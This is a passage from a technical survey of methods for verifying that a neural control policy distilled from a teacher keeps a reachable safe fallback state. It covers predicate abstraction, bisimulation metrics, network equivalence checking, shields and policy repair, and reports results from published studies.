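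Intervals serve the same purpose when the model's probabilities are estimates. Farooq and Iqbal suggest replacing their measured frequencies with 99% confidence intervals, which they expect to raise the proven limit on collisions from 0.3% to about 0.8%. For AG EF fallback, only the lower end of an exit's interval matters. If it is above zero, the exit acts as a must transition, and if it is zero, the exit might not exist. For a transition into a trap, the upper end matters, and no finite number of calibration runs can bring it to zero.

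### Predicate abstraction of neural policies

A program still has to decide which states to merge, and it has to compute the transitions between the merged states without visiting every original state. Predicate abstraction uses a list of true-or-false conditions, called predicates, such as "x is at most 3". It groups states that satisfy exactly the same predicates into one abstract state. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, applies this to environments whose state consists of bounded whole numbers. For each pair of abstract states A and B, it uses a constraint solver to check whether A contains a state in which the network chooses an action that leads into B.

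The network makes this question hard because each of its neurons outputs either zero or its input, whichever is larger, which adds two cases for the solver to check. To save time, the program first allows the state variables to take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and suited to a specialised solver. If this easier problem has no solution, neither does the original. If the solver returns a fractional value for a variable, such as 2.5, the program tries again twice, once with the variable at most 2 and once with it at least 3.

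The test policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. They drove a car round a track, moved six or eight blocks, slid the tiles of a 3 × 3 puzzle and carried packages over a bridge. Listing every reachable state exceeded the 4 GB memory limit on every task except the car's track. For the block-moving policies, predicate abstraction proved every start state safe once the predicates covered everything except the costs of moves. For one puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe. On the track, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, which left no states merged. With enough predicates, checking the environment with a fixed policy was sometimes faster than checking the environment alone, because the policy visits only part of it.

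In that work, people supplied the predicates. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) presents a probabilistic version that finds them automatically. It starts with a very coarse model and looks for a counterexample, which here is a set of paths to unsafe states whose probabilities add up to more than the permitted limit. A counterexample can be spurious because the environment does not allow one of the paths, because the policy never chooses the actions along it, or because the paths are all real but begin in different start states, so their probabilities should not be added. Each spurious counterexample leads to new predicates that rule it out. Since there are finitely many states, the process must end with a correct answer, though not necessarily within the time available.

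The program finished 16 of 32 test cases within a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB per case. For one policy that moves four blocks and has 64 neurons in each hidden layer, it took about two hours to show that the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state is between 0.17 and 0.19. Ten of the 16 finished policies were at least 95% likely to reach an unsafe state in the worst case. For ten of the unfinished cases, the program established only that the probability lies between 0.1 and 1. General-purpose model checkers, given the network as part of the model, solved only one case among them.

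Neither version can decide AG EF fallback as it stands, because both build their abstract models from may transitions. The probabilistic version does obtain lower limits, by confirming that some paths are real. If we replaced the unsafe states with the fallback, a lower limit above zero would prove EF fallback for at least one start state. AG EF fallback needs such a proof for every state the student can reach. A must transition from A to B exists if the student can step into B from every state in A. A constraint solver can check this by searching for a counterexample, using the same encoding of the network. A policy that gets stuck would need separate treatment, because the 2022 version ends a run when the policy chooses an unavailable action and counts that run as safe.

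### Exact answers for a limited number of steps

Some neural agents have state variables that can be any real number, such as the altitude and climb rate of an aircraft. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will ever reach a given state. The proof encodes the memory of a general-purpose computer in the digits of two real numbers, so an algorithm that could decide this could also decide whether an arbitrary program stops, which no algorithm can do.

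The problem becomes solvable if every temporal operator has a deadline. In this bounded version of CTL, the closest formula to AG EF fallback is

AG≤k EF≤m fallback,

A program can check whether, from every state reached within the first k steps, some continuation reaches the fallback within m steps. It writes the network, the environment and the negation of this property as linear constraints. Some variables in these constraints must be 0 or 1, including one per neuron that records whether the neuron is active. A solver then searches for a violation, which is a run of at most k steps to a state from which no continuation reaches the fallback within m steps. The environment must be piecewise linear, meaning that it follows a linear rule within each of finitely many regions.

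This method merges no states, so it handles both quantifiers exactly. Any violation it finds is real, and if it finds none, there is none within the bounds. The drawback is that the constraints must include every continuation to show that none reaches the fallback, whereas for the run that leads to the bad state, the solver can pick one outcome at each step. If each action has three possible outcomes, as on the frozen lake, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 continuations of ten steps.

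Even without nested quantifiers, practical bounds are low. Vinzent and colleagues compared predicate abstraction with a step-by-step search for runs that reach an unsafe state. Within 12 hours, the search covered 12 steps for the smallest car-driving network and at most seven for any policy on the other tasks. It was good at finding short unsafe runs where they existed. For a fallback, a short bound can miss a trap that the student enters after step k. It can also make a state look like a trap when the student can land safely from it but needs more than m steps.

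### Graphs built from logs

Many systems have no model from which to build a chain. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, built a chain from recorded runs instead. They grouped similar states into clusters, used the runs to estimate the transition probabilities between clusters, and passed the resulting graph to Storm. They applied this method to two navigation problems, Maze and Navigation2, and to insulin dosing for a simulated patient.

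Merging states gives such a graph runs that the policy does not have, while gaps in the log leave out runs that it does have. A proof on the graph therefore does not establish that a property holds on every run of the policy, or even on some run. The clusters were also crude. In Navigation2, 83% of them preserved the policy's action, compared with 51% in Maze and 37% in insulin dosing.

Le and colleagues therefore follow the check with falsification, a deliberate search for violations. The search starts from the states with the highest estimated risk and steers the system towards situations that the log covers poorly. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task, while the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. They then added a shield that switches to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. With the shield, Storm found no violations, but the search still found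 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

These counts may include false alarms. The search counts a violation when a learned estimate of future risk passes a threshold, not when the system crashes, and the nudges may put the system into states it would never reach by itself. But the comparison is still a good reason to distrust a clean result on a graph built from logs. Le and colleagues also prove that the two steps together have only a small probability of missing a violation, assuming that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a state already flagged as risky. Confirming that assumption would require much of the knowledge that the check was meant to provide.

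Falsification is good at finding bugs, but it provides no guarantee when it finds none, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. A search for violations of AG EF fallback could propose states that look like traps, but another method would have to show that the student can reach those states and cannot get from them to fallback.

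### What the environment model has to get right

Most of the verification methods that Marzari and colleagues compare check one decision at a time, so they don't need a model of the environment. Only three cover whole runs, and these require the environment's dynamics to be known or approximated conservatively. A conservative model normally allows everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. For example, if a real machine might jam in some state, the model should let it jam there.

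For AG EF fallback, this rule works for traps but not for exits, because a model that allows too much may include a path to the fallback that the real machine lacks. The formula can then hold in the model but fail on the machine. The model should therefore contain every transition that might lead into a trap, but count an exit only if it is certain to exist. This applies the distinction between may and must transitions to the environment instead of the student. If an engineer does not know whether *retire* works on an overheated machine, the transition from the overheated state to F should be a may transition, and the check should return "unknown" if the student depends on it.

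When Vinzent and colleagues compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state, they assume that every choice the model leaves open is resolved in the worst possible way. EF fallback holds if any way of resolving those choices leads to the fallback, so a chance power cut counts as an exit in CTL, but not under the ATL requirement that a controller can guarantee the fallback.

Verification results also depend on the start states. Farooq and Iqbal placed their drones uniformly at random on the grid, and they note that clustered starts or starts near the boundary could produce different results. Their collision figure of 0.3% is an average over starting positions, so a few positions could be much more dangerous. Whether AG EF fallback holds doesn't depend on the probabilities of the start states, but a check that omits a start state can miss a trap that the student reaches only from there.

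Errors in the choice of state variables are the hardest to notice. Suppose the engineers who model the machine do not know that rushing breaks the retirement mechanism. Their model has no W′, and *rush* leads back to W. The program queries the trap student in W and F, builds a two-state chain and correctly reports that AG EF fallback holds for that model. In effect, the engineers merged W and W′ before verification began. Because they did not know this, no transition is marked as uncertain, and the program returns "true" instead of "unknown".

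## Ways to carry a guarantee through distillation

Engineers who verify students after distillation need a new proof for each one, even if they have already verified the teacher. Instead, they can distil a small model of the environment together with the policy and measure how much that model differs from the real environment. They can prove that the student's network agrees with the teacher's on a whole region of inputs. Or they can leave the network unverified and get the guarantee from a separate component, such as a shield or a fallback controller.

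### Bisimulation metrics

Exact bisimulation is all or nothing, and its probabilistic version fails if a single probability is off by a billionth. A bisimulation metric instead assigns each pair of states a distance between 0 and 1, which is 0 exactly when the states are probabilistically bisimilar. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use a version based on labels:

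- d(s, t) = 1 if s and t have different labels;
- d(s, t) = γ · W_d(P(s), P(t)) otherwise.

Here P(s) is the distribution over the states that can follow s, and γ is a discount factor below 1. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total distance over all ways of turning one distribution into the other, where moving probability p from state s′ to state t′ adds p · d(s′, t′) to the total. The definition of d is recursive, but only one function satisfies it.

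As an example, let x be the distance between W in the teacher's closed loop and W in that of the greedy student, which never retires. With probability 0.1 the teacher moves to F while the student stays in W, and those states have different labels, so their distance is 1. With probability 0.9 both stay in W, at distance x. Therefore

x = γ(0.1 · 1 + 0.9x),

which gives x ≈ 0.908 for γ = 0.99.

The metric is useful because it bounds differences in discounted values. One such value is the discounted probability of reaching the fallback, which counts a run that gets there after t steps as γᵗ and a run that never does as 0. Two states at distance d differ in this value by at most d. In the example the difference equals d, with values of 0.908 for the teacher and 0 for the greedy student.

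### Distilling a policy together with a model

Computing the metric directly is impractical when the environment has continuous states and unknown dynamics. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez therefore learn a small discrete model, called a latent model, and use data to limit its average distance from the environment:

1. Run the teacher and record its transitions.
2. Train an encoder that turns each state into a short string of bits, the latent state. Some of the bits copy the state's labels, so the labels are always correct.
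3. At the same time, train a transition function and a reward function for the latent states, and a policy that chooses actions from them. This policy is the student.
4. Run the student in the real environment and measure how well the latent model predicts what happens.
5. Check the required properties on the latent model.

Step 4 measures two local losses. The reward loss is the average difference between real and predicted rewards. The transition loss L_P is the average Wasserstein distance between the real and predicted distributions over the next latent state. Both averages are over the states that the student visits in the long run. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

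average distance between a state and its latent state ≤ γ · L_P / (1 − γ).

The same bound applies to the average difference in the discounted probability of reaching any labelled set of states. A similar bound for the return also includes the reward loss.

These bounds compare the student in the real environment with the same student in the latent model, and do not involve the teacher. A proof about the latent model can therefore carry over to the student, unlike a proof about the teacher. Engineers have to compare the student's return with the teacher's separately.

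About 33,400 steps are enough to estimate the losses to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. For the transition loss, the steps estimate only an upper limit, which is the average of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the latent state that came next. This limit can be far above the true loss when outcomes are random. If every step were a fair coin toss between two latent states, even a perfect model would score 0.5.

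The 2021 method trains a variational autoencoder to make the recorded runs as likely as possible, which lowers the losses only indirectly. Training can also collapse, so that the encoder uses very few latent states, as in one CartPole test where it used only two. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* instead puts the transition loss into the training objective, along with a term that brings the student's long-run behaviour in the latent model closer to the teacher's recorded behaviour. This version avoided the collapse and distilled policies up to ten times faster. The students matched their teachers' returns and sometimes exceeded them.

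The table gives the verified results for γ = 0.99. The last column is the discounted probability of failing before the episode ends. Failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and LunarLander, missing the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, and not reaching and staying in a safe region in Pendulum.

| Task | Latent states | Transition loss (upper limit) | Resulting bound on average distance | Discounted failure probability |
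|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

No distance can exceed 1, so all five bounds are vacuous. The formula from Delgrange and colleagues multiplies the loss by 99 when γ = 0.99, although they write that losses of 0.2 to 0.6 limit the distance itself. The transition loss would have to be about 0.0001 to limit the average distance to 0.01.

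The latent models may be much better than these bounds suggest. The return computed from the model differed from the measured return by 0.04 in LunarLander and by 4.33 in Pendulum, which had the largest gap. If the rewards were scaled as the theory requires, possible returns span a range of 100. However, this is evidence about only the return in each task and does not guarantee anything about the failure probabilities.

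Discounting also makes late failures look less likely than they are. A failure at step 200 counts as 0.13 of a failure. If all of CartPole's failures came at that step, a discounted failure probability of 0.032 would mean an undiscounted probability of 24%.

### Why a small distance can hide a lost exit

Even a tight bound on the distance between start states would not show whether the student satisfies AG EF fallback. The trap student that rushes with probability 0.0001 is within 0.0008 of its teacher in W, but it violates the formula. A machine that retires once in a million steps is at a distance of 0.0001 from one that never retires, but only the first satisfies the formula. Because the discount gives later differences less weight, a student that matches its teacher for 1,000 steps and then enters a trap is at a distance of at most 0.00004 from it.

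A much looser limit would be enough if it held in every state the student can reach. The teacher's discounted probability of reaching the fallback from W is 0.908. Any student state less than 0.908 from the teacher's W therefore has a positive probability of reaching the fallback. The trap, W′, is at a distance of exactly 0.908. If every working state the student can reach were within 0.9 of the teacher's W, AG EF fallback would follow.

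The auto-encoder's bound is an average, so it cannot rule out rare exceptions. Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for individual pairs of states that share a latent state, but it grows as the student visits either state less often. If the student visits one of them once in 1,000 steps, the bound is at least 1,000 times larger than the average one.

Checking AG EF fallback on the latent model would not help either, because the formula holds there whatever the student does. Apart from rounding, the transition function gives each bit a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Every latent state can therefore follow every other, so the fallback is always reachable. Engineers would have to check instead whether the discounted probability of reaching it stays above some threshold.

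The theory also assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that under any policy the system keeps returning to all its states. Tasks with episodes meet this assumption by treating the reset after each episode as an ordinary step. But then even a jammed machine can reach the fallback by waiting for the reset, starting again in W and retiring. To rule this out, the formula should require a route without a reset, AG E[¬reset U fallback]. If we drop the assumption, the guarantee covers only groups of states that the system never leaves. For the trap student, those groups are F and W′, so the guarantee doesn't cover W, where the student makes the decisive choice.

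#### Reducing a known model exactly

If engineers have a model of the environment, they can shrink it without introducing error. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study how to simplify simulated environments for testing any AI agent. One of their reductions merges two histories if every course of action would give the same probabilities of future outcomes after either one. No agent can distinguish the reduced environment from the original, so the same reduction works for the teacher and all its students.

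If the outcomes include the fallback label and all the closed loops are finite, the reduction also preserves AG EF fallback, because the trace distributions are the same. It may not preserve more detailed possibility properties. For example, the early and late machines reduce to the same model, but "whenever the machine is cooling, it can still reach the fallback" is true only of the late one.

### Proving that two networks agree

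Fidelity measures how often two networks choose the same action on a sample of inputs. Equivalence verification is an attempt to prove that they choose the same action on every input in a region, which may contain infinitely many. Differential verification proves a weaker claim, that no output differs by more than a stated amount δ anywhere in the region.

One method uses a constraint solver to search a region for an input on which the two networks disagree. If none exists, they agree throughout the region. As in predicate abstraction, each neuron has two cases, but this method has to cover the neurons of both networks. Comparing two networks the size of the largest that Vinzent and colleagues tested would involve 256 neurons and up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations of cases, although a solver can rule out most of them in groups.

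If the two networks have the same structure, tracking the difference between them takes less computation. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 1.00 in the original network and by 0.99 after rounding, and the input lies between 0 and 10. Separate calculations give output ranges of 0 to 10 and 0 to 9.9, which would allow a difference of up to 10. Subtracting first gives 0.01 times the input, which is at most 0.1. Replacing negative values with zero never increases a difference, so we can continue this calculation from layer to layer. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) lists ReluDiff, a 2020 method for differential verification, among tools that examine a network without the system it controls.

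Tracking differences works well for quantized and pruned networks because their neurons still correspond to those of the original. A distilled student with fewer layers usually has no such correspondence, so engineers must use the more computationally demanding search.

#### Disagreement near decision boundaries

A student is also unlikely to agree exactly with its teacher across a region where the teacher switches between actions. The teacher's scores for "drive" and "wait" are equal at the boundary between them, and a student rarely has its boundary in exactly the same place. The two policies disagree in the strip between their boundaries. Irfan and colleagues suspected this kind of boundary shift when the car running their 8-bit policy waited forever at the stop line.

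If engineers can prove that each of the student's scores is within δ of the teacher's, this limits how wide the strip can be, because the student can then choose only actions that the teacher scores within 2δ of its highest-scoring action. Engineers can therefore verify a closed loop in which the policy may take any of these actions, and the result covers every student within δ of the teacher. In this check, a trap counts if any permitted action might lead to it, while an exit counts only if every permitted action has some outcome that brings the system closer to the fallback.

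If the policies sample from a softmax, a difference of at most δ in the scores changes each action's probability by a factor of at most e²ᵟ. For δ = 0.05, a student distilled from the machine's teacher retires with probability at least 0.1 · e⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 0.090 per step. Its chance of retiring within ten steps is at least 0.61, compared with the teacher's 0.65. An average error over sampled states can't give such a limit.

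#### From equal outputs to equal closed loops

If a proof shows that the teacher and student networks give the same outputs throughout a region, and that region contains every input the teacher can encounter, then their closed loops are identical, as the section on traces showed. The student therefore has AG EF fallback if the teacher does.

Finding a suitable region requires some knowledge of the environment. The safest choice is every input that the sensors can produce, but the networks may disagree on many inputs that never occur. Using a smaller region requires a proof that the teacher stays inside it. For policies with memory, the comparison must also cover every memory state that can arise.

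Continuous actions need a further condition. Suppose the networks' actions differ by at most δ, this changes the next state by at most Bδ, and one step under the teacher multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. The distance between the teacher's run and the student's then satisfies

distanceₜ₊₁ ≤ L · distanceₜ + Bδ.

If L is 0.9, the runs never get further apart than 10Bδ. If L is 1.1, the bound after 100 steps is about 138,000Bδ. A uniform limit on the error is therefore useful when the teacher's control brings nearby states closer together. When L is 0.9, if the teacher can reach the fallback region from every state the student can enter, with a margin of more than 10Bδ, the student can reach it too. The network comparison must cover a region wide enough to include the student's deviations.

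### Shields and fallback controllers

A guarantee enforced outside the network does not depend on how well the student learned. A shield checks the student's proposed action against the recoverable set before the action takes effect. If the action might take the system out of that set, the shield substitutes one that is guaranteed to keep it inside.

For the trap student with the broken retirement mechanism, the recoverable set is {F, W}. The shield blocks *rush*, which leads to W′. If the shield substitutes *work*, the student retires with probability 0.1 and works with probability 0.9, like the teacher, so AG EF fallback holds again. But the greedy student never proposes an action that leaves the set, so the shield lets it work forever and AG EF fallback still fails.

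A fallback controller solves that problem by taking over on request and bringing the system to the fallback. The backward iteration that found the five-state machine's recoverable set also produced such a controller. With this controller and a shield that keeps the machine in that set, any student satisfies "fallback within two steps of every request". If a request can arrive in every reachable state, the whole system, including the controller, also satisfies AG EF fallback.

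The table shows what each component restores. Its third row is the student that stops retiring once its memory bit changes, described in the section on traces.

| Student | AG recoverable, with the shield | AG EF fallback, with the shield | Exit on request, with shield and controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap student | yes | yes | yes |
| Greedy student | yes | no | yes |
| Student with the memory bit | yes | no | yes |
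| Trap student, if the shield's model lacks W′ | no | no | no |

Neither component needs the network's weights, but both need a correct model of what each action can do and sensors that show the current state. In the last row, the shield classifies *rush* as harmless, and the controller cannot retire the machine from W′.

#### A shield for systems with hundreds of variables

Xiong and Jagannathan build a shield for systems that follow known linear rules with bounded noise. They generate a family of linear controllers designed to hold the system near a safe state. An algorithm then searches for a schedule that picks one controller for each block of 100 steps. It computes the states the system could reach under each schedule and stops when it finds a schedule that keeps all of them in the safe region for the whole test of 500 or 1,000 steps.

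They prove this schedule safe for noise larger than the real noise, and the shield uses the difference as a margin within which the network can depart from the verified controller. At each step, the shield computes the range of next states that the network's action could produce under the real noise. It permits the action if that range lies inside the set of start states or inside the range that the controller's action could produce under the larger noise, which the proof already covers. Otherwise the controller acts.

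Verification succeeded for systems with up to 896 state variables, which took 49 minutes on average, and timed out after an hour at 1,792. The largest systems are stacks of a 28-variable helicopter model, so they may be easier to verify than a single system with that many interacting variables. In training a drone to fly in wind, ordinary reinforcement learning violated the safety limits 864,467 times, and shielded training never did. The shielded networks also earned more reward than the unshielded ones on 19 of 24 tasks.

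Xiong and Jagannathan designed the linear controllers separately because distilling them from a network often produced controllers that they could not verify. A network is trained to balance safety against other goals, and a simple copy may preserve neither the safety nor the performance on those goals. For the same reason, engineers can design a fallback controller solely to reach the fallback.

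Their guarantee is that the system stays in a safe region for a fixed number of steps, not that it can reach a fallback. If the safe region lies inside the recoverable set, the guarantee becomes a time-limited version of AG recoverable. The guarantee also comes from the shield rather than the network behind it, so engineers who distil a network trained with a shield have to install the shield with the student to keep the guarantee.

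### Repairing a faulty student

Engineers can also use the recoverable set to correct the student itself. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues repaired students trained on runs of neural teachers. Each student is a set of 20 decision trees. Each tree scores every action, and the student takes the available action with the highest total score.

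The repair loop searches for runs that end in failure and uses fault analysis to identify the decisions that first made failure possible. An optimiser makes the smallest total change to the trees' scores that causes the student to choose a different action in every faulty state found so far. It adds a tree if the existing ones cannot separate the faulty states from one another. When the search finds no new faults, a verifier checks for any remaining unsafe run. If the model is finite and a safe policy exists, the loop eventually produces one, given unlimited time and memory.

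The table shows some of the results, mostly for 10,000 start states that were not used in the repair. A start state counts as unsafe if at least one run from it can fail.

| Task | Unsafe start states, before and after | Runs that reach the goal, before and after | Verified safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport logistics with five jigs | 100% → 0% | 69.4% → 100% | yes |
| Larger one-way truck route | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 98.8% | no |
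| Larger icy one-way route with parking | 99.9% → 21.1% | 46.2% → 46.2% | no |
| Following a car | 22.4% → 0% | 77.6% → 100% | no |
| Stacking eight blocks, one of two versions | 1.3% → 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% | no |

The verifier proved six repaired students safe. In most other cases it ran out of time or memory, so some students listed at 0% in the table may still have unsafe runs. The repairs also corrected faults that the search had not found, because changing a score affects every state that uses it. On the larger one-way route, a simpler repair that changed only the exact faulty states left 95.3% of start states unsafe.

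The block-stacking result shows how a repair can stop a student from reaching its fallback. The repaired student began cycling to avoid failure, and it reached the goal much less often. If we counted leaving the recoverable set as failure, the same repair could produce a student that satisfies AG recoverable but never enters the fallback. Cascioli and colleagues only forbid actions. To restore a path to the fallback, the optimiser would also have to make a particular action score highest in certain states, such as *retire* in W. Engineers can express this requirement in terms of the scores too, but they would then have to check AG EF fallback again.

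### Comparing the methods

| Method | What engineers need | Main cost | What it preserves | AG EF fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoded MDP | recorded runs and an ergodic environment | training the model and measuring its losses | discounted values, on average | no |
| Network comparison | a verified teacher and a region that contains all its inputs | a search that grows with both networks | every property, if all actions agree | yes, if all actions agree |
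| Shield | the recoverable set and the outcomes of each action | a check at every step | AG recoverable | only if the student keeps an exit |
| Shield and fallback controller | the same, and a way to send requests | a check at every step and a second controller | AG recoverable and exit on request | yes, if requests can arrive in every state |
| Repair | a model in which to find faults | repeated search and verification | avoidance of failure, once verified | not by itself |

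The auto-encoder is the only one of these methods that needs no prior model of the environment, and it currently gives the weakest result. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, still describes estimates of a learned model's error as conservative and often static. In his example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut it has rarely visited, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contained no forklifts there. He proposes updating the error estimates as the robot gathers data and treating such a route as uncertified until they have been updated.

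Delgrange also objects that shields and similar methods either need an accurate model or fully known dynamics, or do not scale. This limitation is serious for a warehouse robot, but less so for a machine whose designers know how it retires. A shield needs to model only what affects recovery, while a network comparison may need to cover everything the sensors can detect.

If engineers have a model good enough for a shield, a separate fallback controller gives them a stronger guarantee than a faithful copy of the teacher would. The teacher retires the machine within ten steps with probability 0.65, and a perfect student would do the same. The fallback controller retires the machine from W in one step, whichever student is running.

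Network comparison is most useful when the teacher's safety proof was hard to produce and already allows for some error. Suppose engineers have verified a teacher under more noise than the real system has, as Xiong and Jagannathan did with their linear controllers. If differential verification then shows that the student's deviations from the teacher always stay within the extra noise, the proof covers the student too, and no shield has to check its actions while it runs.
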